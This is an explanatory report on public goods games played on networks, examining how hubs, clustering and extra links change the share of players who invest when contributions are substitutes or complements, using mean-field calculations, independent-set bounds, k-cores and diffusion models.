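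When everyone has the same degree d, a higher d lowers the share of investors, because the solution to θ = (1 − θ)^d falls as d rises. For unequal networks, López-Pintado proves that θ falls when degrees rise, under a condition that, in the two-way case, requires everyone to have at least three neighbours. The effect on the share of investors in unequal networks is again an open question.

### Does redrawing the network matter?

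The least realistic assumption in this model is that the network changes all the time. In the example with hubs, about a fifth of the players at any moment neither invest nor have an investing neighbour, which could not happen in equilibrium on a fixed network.

For large random networks, we can check the results by letting the players choose once each, in random order, starting from no investment. As on the star, this leads to an equilibrium. Suppose everyone has degree 4 and each player chooses at a random time t between 0 and 1. Consider a player who hasn't chosen yet, and let w be the probability that a particular neighbour hasn't invested by time t. When that neighbour's turn comes, they invest only if none of their three other neighbours has done so, which has probability w³. So w falls at the rate w³, starting from 1, which gives

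w = 1/√(1 + 2t).

A player who chooses at time t invests with probability w⁴ = 1/(1 + 2t)². The average of this probability over t from 0 to 1 is exactly 1/3.

The same method gives about 48% when three quarters of the players have degree 2 and the rest have degree 10, and about 24% when everyone has degree 8. All three figures are higher than in the mean-field model, but they rank in the same order. Hubs free-ride less than they do in that model, but still only about 15% of them invest.

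### Why neighbours seem to free-ride more than they do

Hubs raise the share of investors in these examples partly because they appear so often among other people's neighbours. This is a consequence of the friendship paradox: on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. In random networks, the expected degree of a neighbour exceeds the mean degree by the variance of the degrees divided by the mean (Jackson 2017, *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms*). In the example with degrees 2 and 10, the mean is 4 and the variance is 12, so a neighbour has 4 + 12/4 = 7 neighbours on average.

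Real networks show the same effect. In an Indian village of 135 households, Jackson compares the average degree of each household's neighbours with the household's own degree. The average ratio is 1.43.

When contributions are substitutes, the best-connected people invest least, so players who judge the population by their neighbours overestimate free-riding. In the example, 44% of players invest, but only 25% of links lead to an investor. Someone who took their neighbours as typical would conclude that 75% of people free-ride or go without, when the true figure is 56%.

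Jackson shows that this raises investment. In his version of the best-shot game, players differ in how much they value the good. Suppose a player with d neighbours values it at v, and each neighbour provides it with probability π. Investing is worthwhile when

v ≥ c/(1 − π)^d.

Players in a network meet more high-degree players than they would if meetings were random. They therefore face a lower π, which lowers the v needed to make investing worthwhile. As a result, players of every degree are at least as willing to invest as they would be under random meetings.

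López-Pintado's model can be used to measure the effect because it includes the case where everyone is equally visible. With the same degrees of 2 and 10, the share of investors is 34% in that case, compared with 44% when hubs are five times as visible as other players. The share rises from 44% to 57% among players with two neighbours, and from 2% to 6% among hubs. More generally, López-Pintado proves that the share of investors never falls as well-connected players become more visible.

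Unequal degrees raise the share of investors here in two ways. Some players observe few others and so seldom see an investor, which raises the share from 28% to 34%. The people they do observe are more often hubs, which raises it further to 44%.

This can happen without players making a mistake. In a local public goods game, only a player's own neighbours matter to that player, and those neighbours do invest less than the population as a whole. Players overestimate free-riding only if they judge everyone else by what they see.

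The effect depends on hubs valuing the good no more than others do. If people choose how many connections to have, those who value the good most may also want more neighbours. Because valuing the good more makes them less inclined to free-ride on those neighbours, Jackson concludes that the overall effect on investment is ambiguous.

### Could extra links explain the fall in the simulations?

If unequal degrees tend to raise investment under substitutes, the fall that Yu and colleagues report needs another explanation. The networks with more hubs may also have had more links, which can lower investment, as in the example where everyone has eight neighbours.

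But their players did not play the best-shot game, so the next table shows the mean-field calculation again, using the response probabilities from the previous section. Each neighbour now invests with probability θ, and the probability that a link leads to a given player is proportional to that player's degree.

| Degrees | Mean degree | Best-shot game | α = 0.9, β = 2 | α = 0.5, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
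| All 4 | 4 | 28% | 35% | 19% |
| Three quarters 2, one quarter 10 | 4 | 44% | 40% | 20% |
| All 8 | 8 | 19% | 28% | 16% |
| Three quarters 4, one quarter 20 | 8 | 34% | 34% | 18% |
| Three quarters 2, one quarter 26 | 8 | 55% | 42% | 20% |

At the same mean degree, networks with unequal degrees still have a larger share of investors, but the difference is much smaller than in the best-shot game. With four neighbours on average, hubs raise the share by 16 percentage points in the best-shot game, 5 points at the high parameter values and about 1 point at the middle ones. A player in these simulations may keep investing despite having an investing neighbour, or may not want to invest even without one, so hubs' choices affect other players less.

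Extra links lower investment when every player receives them. Doubling every degree in the network with hubs, from 2 and 10 to 4 and 20, reduces the share of investors from 40% to 34% at the high parameter values. Raising only the hubs' degree, from 10 to 26, also doubles the mean degree, but the share hardly changes, and in the best-shot game it rises from 44% to 55%. This is because most players have the same number of neighbours as before, and those neighbours are more likely to be free-riding hubs.

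So an increase in mean degree could explain the reported fall, but only if ordinary players gained neighbours too. This would have happened if Yu and colleagues used the standard Barabási–Albert model and varied the number of links each newcomer forms. That number is also the smallest degree in the network, so raising it gives more neighbours to the least connected players as well as to the hubs.

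If the simulation used a modified model that kept the smallest degree the same, the extra links would probably not explain the fall in the share of investors. We can test this by applying the mean-field calculation to power-law networks of 4,000 players with a smallest degree of 2. Lowering the exponent from 2.7167 to 2.0374, the highest and lowest values in the simulation, raises the mean degree from about 4 to about 11. Yet the share of investors rises from about 41% to 52% in the best-shot game, and from about 41% to 44% with α = 0.9 and β = 2. With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, it stays at about 21%.

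These calculations show that free-riding by hubs is not enough to explain a fall in the overall share of investors. In a large random network with a fixed number of links, the players around the hubs can more than make up for it. The calculations leave out clustering and any tendency of hubs to link to one another, both of which could matter in a real or simulated network. They also do not show how the simulated networks were built, which only the missing mean degrees could settle.

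## When contributions are substitutes, why does clustering reduce the share of investors?

In the best-shot game, where one investor is enough for a whole neighbourhood, adding clustering lowers the share of investors if everyone keeps the same number of neighbours. With four neighbours each, the share is 33% in the large random networks of the previous section, which have almost no clustering, and 20% in a network of separate cliques. When contributions are more gradual substitutes, the effect can shrink, and clustering raises the share if the cost of investing is low enough.

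### Free-riders with more investors than they need

Suppose a player has four neighbours who don't know one another. In the best-shot game all four can invest, because none of them benefits from the others' investments. If all four know one another, at most one of them can invest in equilibrium, since a second could stop and rely on the first. Davies and Kang (2025), in *The hard-core model in graph theory*, give a similar intuition for networks without triangles. No two of a player's neighbours are then linked, so they form an independent set, and we would expect such networks to contain large independent sets.

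Counting links makes this more precise. Let everyone have d neighbours and let s be the share of investors. No two investors are neighbours, so all d links of every investor lead to non-investors. If the average non-investor has m investing neighbours, then s × d = (1 − s) × m, which gives

s = m/(d + m).

Every non-investor has at least one investing neighbour, so the average number of investing neighbours per non-investor, m, is at least 1, and the share of investors, s, is at least 1/(d + 1). Separate cliques of d + 1 players reach this minimum because each non-investor has exactly one investing neighbour. In the large random network with four neighbours each, s is 1/3 and m is 2, so the average non-investor has one more investing neighbour than necessary. Clustering lowers the share of investors by removing this duplication.

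The lower limit of 1/(d + 1) applies to every equilibrium on a network with equal degrees, so no order of play can produce a smaller share of investors than separate cliques do. Some networks without cliques can match that share. On a ring of 30 players, every third player can invest, which gives the same 33% as ten triangles. But players who choose independently are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. On the 20-player regular network that Dall'Asta and colleagues examined, only 2 of the 128 equilibria have as few investors as four cliques of five. To compare typical outcomes, we need a rule for how players reach an equilibrium.

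### Choosing in random order

As in the previous section, players start with no investment and each choose once, in random order. Mathematicians call this procedure the random greedy algorithm, while chemists call it random sequential adsorption because particles that land on a surface can block the sites next to them. Chemists were studying it as early as 1931, according to Krivelevich, Mészáros and colleagues (2019), in *Greedy Maximal Independent Sets via Local Limits*.

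A player with d neighbours chooses before all of them with probability 1/(d + 1), because each of these d + 1 people is equally likely to go first. If the player does go first, no neighbour has invested yet, so the player invests. The probability of investing is therefore at least 1/(d + 1), and the expected number of investors is at least

1/(d₁ + 1) + 1/(d₂ + 1) + … + 1/(dₙ + 1),

where d₁ to dₙ are the degrees of the n players. This is the Caro–Wei bound. Caro and Wei found it independently as a lower limit on the size of the largest independent set, as Kelly and Postle (2024), in *Improving the Caro-Wei bound and applications to Turán stability*, explain. Davies (2026), in *Random independent sets and local sparsity*, notes that a well-known proof of it amounts to analysing this random-order procedure.

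The expected number of investors equals the bound only if the network consists of separate cliques. In a clique, only the first player to choose invests, and everyone else free-rides. In any other network, some player B has two neighbours, A and C, who are not neighbours of each other. If A, B and C are the first three to choose, in that order, then A invests, B free-rides on A, and C invests despite choosing after B. This possibility raises C's probability of investing above the minimum.

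If A and C were also neighbours, A's investment would have stopped both B and C from investing. A triangle reduces investment because one player's investment gives both of the others a reason to free-ride.

The bound depends only on the players' degrees, not on how their links are arranged. So if a network consists of separate cliques, no other network with the same degrees has a lower expected number of investors.

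### How large is the difference?

For a large random regular network, we can generalise the previous section's calculation, which gave 1/3 for four neighbours. With d neighbours each, the probability w that a particular neighbour has not yet invested falls at the rate w^(d − 1) instead of w³, and a player invests with probability w^d instead of w⁴. The average over time is then

½ × [1 − (d − 1)^(−2/(d − 2))]

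for d of 3 or more. Krivelevich and colleagues credit this formula to Wormald and derive it again with a more general method. For two neighbours each, the corresponding network is a long ring, where the share is (1 − e^(−2))/2.

| Neighbours per player | Separate cliques | Large random regular network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 43.2% (long ring) |
| 3 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 21.1% |
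| 20 | 4.8% | 14.0% |

The random network has 1.3 times as many investors as the cliques when players have two neighbours, and almost three times as many when they have twenty. These are averages over all orders of play, but Krivelevich and colleagues prove that in large networks of this kind almost every order gives a share close to the average.

When each player has two neighbours, the share of investors is similar if every equilibrium is equally likely. Higuita-Diaz, López and Roldán-Correa (2026) compare this model with random order in *Random Sequential Adsorption versus the Uniform Ensemble of Jammed Configurations*. With equally likely equilibria, the share is about 41% on a long line, which behaves like a long ring. This share and the one under random order are both well above the 33% for triangles.

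The table alone doesn't show whether triangles make the difference, because large random regular networks have few short loops of any kind. Regular square and honeycomb grids have many short loops but no triangles. In *Extended series expansions for random sequential adsorption*, Gan and Wang (1997) estimate the share at 36.4% on a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, and 37.9% on a honeycomb grid, where everyone has three. These shares are slightly higher than those of random networks with the same degree, probably because a player at the opposite corner of a square can stop two of someone's neighbours from investing without affecting that person's own incentive.

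### Networks with some clustering

The Caro–Wei bound shows that complete clustering gives the lowest share of investors, but not that each additional triangle lowers it. We need to examine networks between the two extremes to check that.

One example comes from a result about matchings, which are sets of links with no endpoints in common. Suppose each link in a large random network is a player, and two players are neighbours if their links share an endpoint. If every point in the network has three links, each player has four neighbours and belongs to two triangles. Two of the six pairs of neighbours are therefore also neighbours of each other, so the clustering coefficient is 1/3.

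If each link, taken in random order, joins the matching whenever it can, a formula in Gamarnik and Goldberg's *Randomized greedy algorithms for independent sets and matchings in regular graphs* (2008) gives an average of 7/16 chosen links per point. The network has 3/2 links per point, so the share of investors is 7/16 ÷ 3/2 = 7/24, or 29.2%. Applying the same conversion to Gan and Wang's estimate for matchings on the honeycomb grid gives 29.3%, compared with 36.4% on the square grid, which has no triangles.

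We can also give every player one clique, with k other members, and j separate links to random players. Let u be the probability that the neighbour on a particular separate link has not invested. Call a player's turn open if none of their separate links leads to an investor at that time, and let q be the probability that a particular clique member has not yet had an open turn. The probability that none of the k other members has invested is q^k, because a member who has an open turn invests unless another member already has. Both u and q start at 1. Then q falls at the rate u^j, and u falls at the rate q^k × u^(j − 1). The share of investors is the average of q^k × u^j over time.

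The next table combines these results for players with exactly four neighbours.

| Each player's links | Clustering coefficient | Share of investors |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate links | 0 | 33.3% |
| One triangle and two separate links | 1/6 | 30.7% |
| Two triangles | 1/3 | 29.2% |
| One clique of four and one separate link | 1/2 | 24.9% |
| One clique of five | 1 | 20.0% |

The share falls at every step, and about three fifths of the total fall has happened by the time clustering reaches one half.

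Networks based on distance show a similar difference. In *Corrected mean-field model for random sequential adsorption on random geometric graphs*, Dhara, van Leeuwaarden and Mukherjee (2016) scatter points at random in a square and link those within a fixed distance of each other, which gives a clustering coefficient of about 0.59. In their simulations with 1,000 players and ten neighbours on average, 16% of players invest. An Erdős–Rényi network has almost the same distribution of degrees but very little clustering. According to Krivelevich and colleagues, the share of investors in that network is ln(1 + d)/d for mean degree d, or 24% for ten neighbours. With thirty neighbours on average, the share is 6% in the distance-based network and 11% in the Erdős–Rényi network. The number of links and the spread of degrees can't explain these gaps, although well-connected players in the distance-based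 network also tend to be neighbours of one another.

Dhara and colleagues also have a formula for networks made of households, whose members are all linked to each other, plus random links between households. With the parameter for mean degree set to 4, the formula gives an investor share of 40% with no links inside households, 32% when half the links are meant to be inside them, and 20% when all of them are. Some of this fall comes from extra links, because large households contain more players than small ones, which raises the average number of neighbours from 4 to about 4.7 in the second case and 4.8 in the third.

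Research on the equilibrium with the most investors also suggests that clustering reduces their share. Shearer showed that in networks without triangles, the largest independent set contains at least about ln(d)/d of the players when d is large, far more than the 1/(d + 1) that cliques allow. Davies extends this type of guarantee to networks with few triangles, and it weakens as neighbourhoods become denser. But we can't infer from a guarantee about the largest set how many players invest when they choose for themselves.

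### Hubs push the other way

The Caro–Wei bound also shows why hubs and clustering can have opposite effects. The function 1/(d + 1) is convex, so unequal degrees raise its average, as they did for (1 − θ)^d in the previous section. A player with four neighbours has a minimum chance of investing of 20%, which rises to 33% with two neighbours but falls only to 9% with ten.

In the earlier example, three quarters of the players have two neighbours and one quarter have ten, so the bound is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/11, or 27%. If everyone had four neighbours, it would be 20%. Sorting the players in the example into separate cliques of three and eleven makes the bound exact. The large random network from the previous section has the same degrees.

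| | Everyone has 4 neighbours | Three quarters have 2, one quarter have 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cliques | 20% | 27% |
| Large random network | 33% | 48% |

At the same mean degree, unequal degrees raise the share of investors in both rows, and clustering lowers it in both columns. The cliques of eleven have no hubs in the usual sense, because all their members have the same number of neighbours. In the random network, players with ten neighbours mostly serve as hubs for players with two.

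Trees are connected networks without loops, so they offer a comparison with no clustering. Any tree with n players has n − 1 links, so all trees of the same size have the same mean degree. Krivelevich and colleagues prove that a line has the lowest expected number of investors of any tree of its size. Shaikh (2026) notes in *Variance of random greedy independent sets in triangle-free graphs* that a star has the highest. In large trees, the share of investors is 43% on a line and 50% on a tree chosen at random, and it approaches 100% on a star.

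Unlike the limit for equal degrees, the Caro–Wei bound does not apply to every equilibrium when degrees are unequal. For a star with ten players, the bound is 1/10 + 9/2 = 4.6 investors, but only the centre invests if it chooses first. A rule that lets hubs choose early could therefore reverse their effect.

### What if one investor isn't enough?

In the best-shot game, one investing neighbour is enough to make a player stop. Now suppose that a player wants to invest whenever at most k neighbours do. The best-shot game is the case k = 0. In a clique of d + 1 players, exactly k + 1 of them then invest. For other networks with equal degrees, we can extend the link count from earlier. If the average investor has i investing neighbours, each investor has d − i links to non-investors on average, so

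s = m/(m + d − i).

In separate cliques, i = k and m = k + 1. In any other equilibrium, i is at most k and m is at least k + 1. Without clustering, free-riders may have more investing neighbours than they need to stop investing, which raises the share of investors. But investors may also have fewer investing neighbours than they would tolerate, which lowers the share. This second effect cannot occur in the best-shot game, because investors there never have investing neighbours.

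At the other extreme, k = d − 1, and a player free-rides only if every neighbour invests. Then m is always d, so only the second effect remains and clustering raises the share of investors. With four neighbours each, 80% of players invest if the network consists of separate cliques. In a large random regular network where everyone invests at first and players reconsider once in random order, 67% invest. The non-investors now form the maximal independent set, so each share is 100% minus the corresponding share in the best-shot game.

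With the concave benefit function used in the first examples, cliques can have fewer or more investors than a random network, depending on the cost of investing. For players with four neighbours, cliques have fewer investors at a cost of 10 (k = 0) and more at a cost of 1.5 (k = 3). At the original cost of 6, k is 1 and 40% of players in cliques invest. Counting links only limits the share in other networks to between 33% and 57%, so it doesn't show whether cliques have fewer or more investors at that cost.

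In the game that Yu and colleagues simulated, players differ in how many investing neighbours they will tolerate. We can calculate the share of investors in a clique of five from the response probabilities, because at least j players invest exactly when at least j of the five are willing to invest alongside j − 1 others. This share is 34% for α = 0.9 and β = 2, and 19% for α = 0.5 and β = 1.5. The mean-field shares for players with four neighbours and no clustering are 35% and 19%.

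The mean-field figures are only approximate, but they suggest that even complete clustering has little effect with these payoffs. The rise from 0.37 to 0.41 in the small-world simulations is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in investment that Yu and colleagues report.

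## When contributions are complements, do hubs and clusters sustain investment?

Under complements, investors give their neighbours more reason to invest, so a group of players can keep one another investing. If every player needs the same number of investing neighbours in order to invest, and that number is no higher than the mean degree, hubs can only reduce the largest share of investors that the network can sustain. If the number is higher, hubs or clusters can support a small group of investors where a network with equal degrees would have none. Clustering can also help investment spread from a few players, but it can stop investment from entering tightly knit groups.

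### The largest equilibrium

Suppose all players have the same cost c and the same convex benefit function g. The marginal benefit g(n + 1) − g(n) rises with the number of investing neighbours n. Let k be the smallest n at which it reaches c. A player invests if at least k neighbours do. In the convex example from the first section, k is 3.

The k-core of a network is the largest group of players in which everyone has at least k neighbours inside the group. If exactly these players invest, nobody wants to change, because each member has at least k investing neighbours and any outsider with that many would belong to the core. No equilibrium can include investors outside the core, because adding them would make a larger group with the same property. The k-core is therefore the largest equilibrium. In *Network Threshold Games*, Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024) credit this result to a 2017 paper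 by Gagnon and Goyal.

We can find the core by starting with everyone investing, then repeatedly removing anyone with fewer than k investing neighbours until everyone left has at least k. This pruning is the same as best-response dynamics starting from full investment.

In an example with seven players and k = 3, A, B, C and D all know one another. E knows A, B and F, and F also knows C and G.

| Round | Who stops investing | Investing neighbours they had left |
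|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | F |
| 2 | F | C and E |
| 3 | E | A and B |

A, B, C and D still have three investing neighbours each, so the pruning ends with four of the seven players (57%) investing. E and F also have three neighbours, but they drop out because they relied on people who dropped out before them. If G had two more links, to A and D, all seven would keep investing.

Nobody investing is also an equilibrium here, since no player wants to be the first, and there can be others between this one and the equilibrium with the most investors. Yu and colleagues state that in any equilibrium where only some players invest, the investors form the k-core, but this is only guaranteed for the equilibrium with the most investors. For example, in two separate triangles with k = 2, one triangle can invest while the other does not, even though both are in the k-core.

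The most plausible equilibrium depends on how players make decisions. Langtry and colleagues show that if players move one at a time, in any order, and can see earlier moves and look ahead, they reach the largest equilibrium. The early movers invest because they can work out that the others will follow. If players start from no investment and react only to what their neighbours are doing now, they reach the smallest equilibrium.

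The same method works when players need different numbers of investing neighbours, as they do in the simulations by Yu and colleagues. Langtry and colleagues divide the strength of each player's links by the number of investing neighbours that player needs, so someone who needs four counts each investing neighbour as a quarter, and everyone needs a total of 1. Pruning the adjusted network gives the largest equilibrium.

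### Hubs invest, but do others?

Galeotti and colleagues analyse complements with the same assumption that they use for substitutes, that players know only their own degree. Suppose each neighbour invests with probability q and each investing neighbour adds v to a player's gain from investing. A player with d neighbours then invests when

v × d × q ≥ c.

The left-hand side rises with d, so only players above some threshold degree invest. This reverses the result for substitutes. Unlike under substitutes, there may be several equilibria, including one where nobody invests.

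Galeotti and colleagues prove that, if a player's degree carries no information about the neighbours' degrees, better-connected players invest at least as much as others in every equilibrium of this type. The result can fail if players link mainly to others with the same degree. Hubs may then all choose not to invest because they expect other hubs not to, while less connected players invest.

They also show that better-connected neighbours support more investment. If neighbours' degrees rise, every equilibrium in which investment rises with degree has a new counterpart in which players of each degree invest at least as much as before. This requires that well-connected players do not tend to have poorly connected neighbours. When contributions are substitutes, by contrast, the same change makes the neighbours of a player at the threshold less likely to invest.

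Neither result covers what happens to the share of investors when degrees become more unequal and the number of links stays the same. We can work this out by comparing k-cores. If everyone has d neighbours, everyone can invest when k is at most d, and nobody can when k is higher. Making degrees unequal therefore cannot raise the largest equilibrium when k is at most the mean degree, because everyone already invests, and cannot lower it when k is above the mean degree, because nobody does.

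The mean degree also limits how much hubs and clusters can raise investment. Each investor needs at least k links, so if a share s of players invest, s × k cannot exceed the mean degree. With a mean degree of 4 and k = 8, for example, at most half of the players can invest.

Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes (2006), in *k-core organization of complex networks*, derive equations for the size of the k-core in large random networks. Consider the earlier example where three quarters of players have two neighbours and one quarter have ten. When k is 3 or more, only the hubs can belong to the core. Let w be the probability that a link leads to someone who would keep investing if the player at this end did. Five eighths of links lead to hubs, and such a hub needs k − 1 investors among its nine other neighbours, so

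w = 5/8 × (probability that at least k − 1 of 9 neighbours invest),

where each neighbour invests with probability w. A hub belongs to the core if at least k of its ten neighbours invest.

The table gives the largest share of investors in three large random networks, all with a mean degree of 4.

| Investing neighbours needed (k) | Everyone has 4 neighbours | Three quarters have 2, one quarter have 10 | Nine tenths have 2, one tenth have 22 |
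|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 24% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

At k = 3 and k = 4, the hubs can sustain one another's investment but players with two neighbours cannot invest, so the share who invest is much lower than with equal degrees. Hubs help only in the last column (k = 8), where they have enough neighbours to keep investing.

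The middle column shows that investment can collapse even when hubs have enough investing neighbours on average. If all the hubs with ten neighbours invested, they would average 6.25 investing neighbours, more than the five needed when k = 5, but some would have four or fewer. When those hubs stop investing, others fall below five, and eventually nobody invests.

### Starting investment and sustaining it

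Hubs can make investment easier to start even when they reduce the share of players who end up investing. *Diffusion on Social Networks* (Jackson and Yariv, 2005) shows this with another mean-field model. Players differ in their ratio of benefits to costs, r, and in each period they respond to what their neighbours did in the previous one.

In one version, the benefit of investing is proportional to the number of investing neighbours. If x is the probability that a neighbour invests, a player with d neighbours invests when r × d × x ≥ 1. If r is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the fraction of players with degree d who invest is 1 − 1/(2dx), or zero if that is negative.

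To find x, we average this fraction over neighbours, who are more likely to have high degrees. If players of every degree are investing to some extent, the average is

x = 1 − 1/(2 × mean degree × x).

The equation no longer depends on the spread of degrees. With a mean degree of 4, it has two solutions, 0.15 and 0.85. When everyone has four neighbours, 0.15 is a tipping point. Investment dies out below it and grows above it until 85% of players invest. Jackson and Yariv, in *Diffusion of Behavior and Equilibrium Properties in Network Games* (2007), describe tipping points as unstable equilibria, because a small push in either direction moves players towards a stable one.

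If degrees are 2 and 10 instead, the higher solution is still 0.85, but this is now only the chance that a neighbour invests. About 94% of hubs and 71% of the other players invest, so the share in the whole population is 77%. Because of the friendship paradox, players see a higher rate of investment among their neighbours than in the whole population, whereas under substitutes they see a lower one.

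The tipping point changes as well. When investment is rare, only hubs have enough investing neighbours to join in, so the equation becomes

x = 5/8 × (1 − 1/(20x)),

and its lower solution is about 0.05. Suppose a random 10% of players start by investing. If everyone has four neighbours, investment collapses. In the network with hubs, the hubs respond first, their neighbours follow, and investment grows to 77%.

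These results depend on how benefits change with degree. In Jackson and Yariv's formula, a spread in degrees can raise x if benefits grow less than proportionally with a player's number of investing neighbours, but lowers x if they grow more than proportionally. A later review, Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Diffusion, Strategic Interaction, and Social Structure*, gives the more general result that when better-connected players are more inclined to invest, raising neighbours' degrees lowers tipping points and raises stable levels of investment.

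Mean-field models are least reliable where small changes have large effects. *Unstable diffusion in social networks* (2021) cites tests showing that they can be inaccurate when the number of links is close to the level at which cascade size changes suddenly. The tipping points above are therefore rougher estimates than the stable shares.

### Why a network full of hubs may sustain very little

The Barabási–Albert model produces large hubs, but its networks cannot sustain investment when k is high. If each newcomer forms m links, the mean degree is close to 2m. Everyone has at least m neighbours, so everyone can invest when k is at most m, but nobody can when k is m + 1.

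In any group of players, the one who joined the network last formed only m links to earlier arrivals. Any links that player has gained since are to later arrivals, who are outside the group. The player therefore has at most m neighbours in the group, so the network has no (m + 1)-core unless there is a densely linked group among the players who were there at the start.

Let k be 3 again. If each newcomer forms two links, the mean degree is about 4, but everyone eventually stops investing. The most recent arrivals stop first because they have only two neighbours, which leaves the players who arrived before them with too few investing neighbours. Even a hub with hundreds of neighbours eventually has none who invest. If every player had exactly four neighbours, everyone could keep investing.

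An Erdős–Rényi network falls between these two. Dorogovtsev and colleagues calculate that the highest k for which it has a core is about 0.78 times the mean degree. With a mean degree of 10, that gives the following comparison:

| Network with mean degree 10 | Highest k that sustains investment | Share who can invest at that k |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 10 | 100% |
| Erdős–Rényi | 7 | about 74% |
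| Barabási–Albert | 5 | 100% |

Dorogovtsev and colleagues find that removing a random 1.2% of players destroys the entire Erdős–Rényi core at k = 7, although the network stays connected until about 90% are removed. A few players who never invest could have the same effect.

Hubs sustain investment at much higher thresholds in some other scale-free networks. When links are random and the power-law exponent is between 2 and 3, an infinitely large network has a k-core for every k, because the hubs have so many neighbours that enough hubs are linked to each other even when k is high. But the cores at high k are small. If the exponent is 2.5, the fraction of players in the core is roughly (smallest degree/k)³ when k is well above the smallest degree, so doubling k shrinks the core to an eighth of its size.

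In finite networks, the degree of the largest hubs limits the highest k-core. If the degree exponent is 2.5 and degrees range from 4 to 2,000, the mean degree is about 12. The formulas by Dorogovtsev and colleagues then give a highest core at about k = 22, well above what a regular network with twelve neighbours per player could sustain, but this core contains only about 0.06% of the players.

Degrees alone can also predict the cores of a real network poorly. Dorogovtsev and colleagues use the degree distribution of a map of the Internet's routers to predict that its highest core is at k = 10, but an earlier study that pruned the map found cores up to k = 32. Dorogovtsev and colleagues attribute the difference to the tendency of routers with particular degrees to link to one another, which their calculation leaves out.

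### Can hubs explain the rise in the simulations?

Yu and colleagues report that more hubs raise investment when contributions are complements. In their model, players need different numbers of investing neighbours before they invest, and some need none, so a single k-core cannot describe the outcome. The next table therefore repeats the mean-field calculation from the section on hubs under substitutes, with their payoffs for complements.

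| Degrees | Mean degree | α = 0.1, β = 2 | α = 0.5, β = 1.5 | α = 0.9, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 4 | 8% | 58% | 93% |
| Three quarters 2, one quarter 10 | 4 | 12% | 55% | 90% |
| All 8 | 8 | 25% | 73% | 97% |
| Three quarters 2, one quarter 26 | 8 | 37% | 61% | 91% |

At the same mean degree, hubs raise the share of investors in the first column and lower it in the other two. The difference comes from how players respond to additional investing neighbours. When α = 0.1 and β = 2, each additional investing neighbour, up to at least the fourth, raises the probability that a player invests by ten percentage points. Hubs gain as much from their extra links as other players lose from having fewer. Hubs are also over-represented among neighbours, so everyone's neighbours are more likely to invest, and the overall share rises.

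At the higher values of α, most of the response comes from the first few investing neighbours. A hub that already has eight gains little from a ninth, while a player with only two neighbours would gain more from a third or fourth. Unequal degrees therefore hurt the less connected players more than they help the hubs.

Extra links raise investment in all three columns, whether everyone gets them or only the hubs do. Under complements, extra links could explain the simulated trend in either case, whereas under substitutes they could do so only if ordinary players received them too. Because the mean degrees are missing, the reported rise in investment is weak evidence that the hubs themselves caused it.

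### Do clusters help players keep investing?

When players are identical and all have the same number of neighbours, clustering does not affect the largest equilibrium. With four neighbours each, for example, everyone can invest at k = 4 whether the network is random, a ring or a set of separate cliques. Clustering can matter when some players have more neighbours than others, because it may bring together players who have enough links to support one another.

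*Analytical results for bond percolation and k-core sizes on clustered networks* (Gleeson and Melnik, 2008) measures this effect by building cliques into random networks. A clique member with d neighbours has d − 1 of them inside the clique and one outside. The number of players in cliques can vary while the degree distribution stays the same.

In one example, the degrees follow an Erdős–Rényi network's distribution with a mean of 3. The network has no core above k = 2 without cliques, but with them it has cores at every higher k for which some cliques have enough members, although these cores become very small. In another example, the degrees follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5, from a minimum of 3 to a maximum of 30, and cliques produce cores up to k = 30. Simulations with 100,000 players agree with the calculations, except for cores too small to measure reliably.

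The cliques survive pruning because each member has only one neighbour outside the clique. A member with more than k neighbours still has at least k after losing that one. Gleeson and Melnik warn that this structure is artificial and that such cliques are probably not the main source of triangles in real networks.

Adding cliques in this model creates triangles, but it also links well-connected players to one another, because all the players in a clique have the same degree. These links sustain investment at high k. In the earlier network, a quarter of the players have ten neighbours and the rest have two. If we sort them into cliques of eleven and three, the players with ten neighbours can keep investing up to k = 10, compared with k = 4 when all the links are random. They could do the same in a random network of their own with hardly any triangles, as long as each had ten neighbours in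 it.

### Clusters can spread investment

Clustering has a clearer effect on whether investment can spread from a few players. Suppose the players form a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on each side, k is 2, and nobody invests at first. Two adjacent players are then persuaded to invest and to keep investing for one round. The players on either side of this pair are each linked to both investors, so both start investing. Each of the original investors now has three investing neighbours and no longer needs persuading. Investment then spreads by one player on each side per round until everyone invests.

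In a random network where each player has four neighbours, the same two investors usually don't lead anyone else to invest, because a third player would have to be linked to both of them. With 1,000 players, the chance that such a player exists is about 0.7%. Without one, each of the two has only one investing neighbour and stops investing as soon as they are free to.

A random network needs many more initial investors. Suppose a fraction p of players, chosen at random, always invest. Let y be the probability that a neighbour never invests as long as the player at this end doesn't. That neighbour must not be one of the committed investors and must have at most one investor among three other neighbours, so

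y = (1 − p) × (3y² − 2y³).

When the share of committed investors, p, is above 1/9, the only solution is y = 0, and everyone eventually invests. Below that level, investment stalls. If 5% of players are committed investors, only about 7% end up investing. On a ring of 1,000 players, however, a random 5% of committed investors would almost certainly convert everyone, because two within four places of each other are enough.

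*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested a similar prediction with 1,528 people recruited through health websites. Each participant had anonymous "health buddies" and received a message whenever one joined an online health forum. In each of six trials, Centola placed one group in a clustered network and another in a random network with the same number of neighbours per person. Joining spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks, where 54% of people joined on average, compared with 38% in the random ones. People were also more likely to join after a second message than after one.

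Centola's experiment supports the idea that repeated encouragement from a cluster can spread a behaviour. But it was not a public goods game, because joining was free and Centola did not set payoffs that made joining worthwhile only if enough neighbours joined. It therefore doesn't show that people will pay for something that benefits their neighbours.

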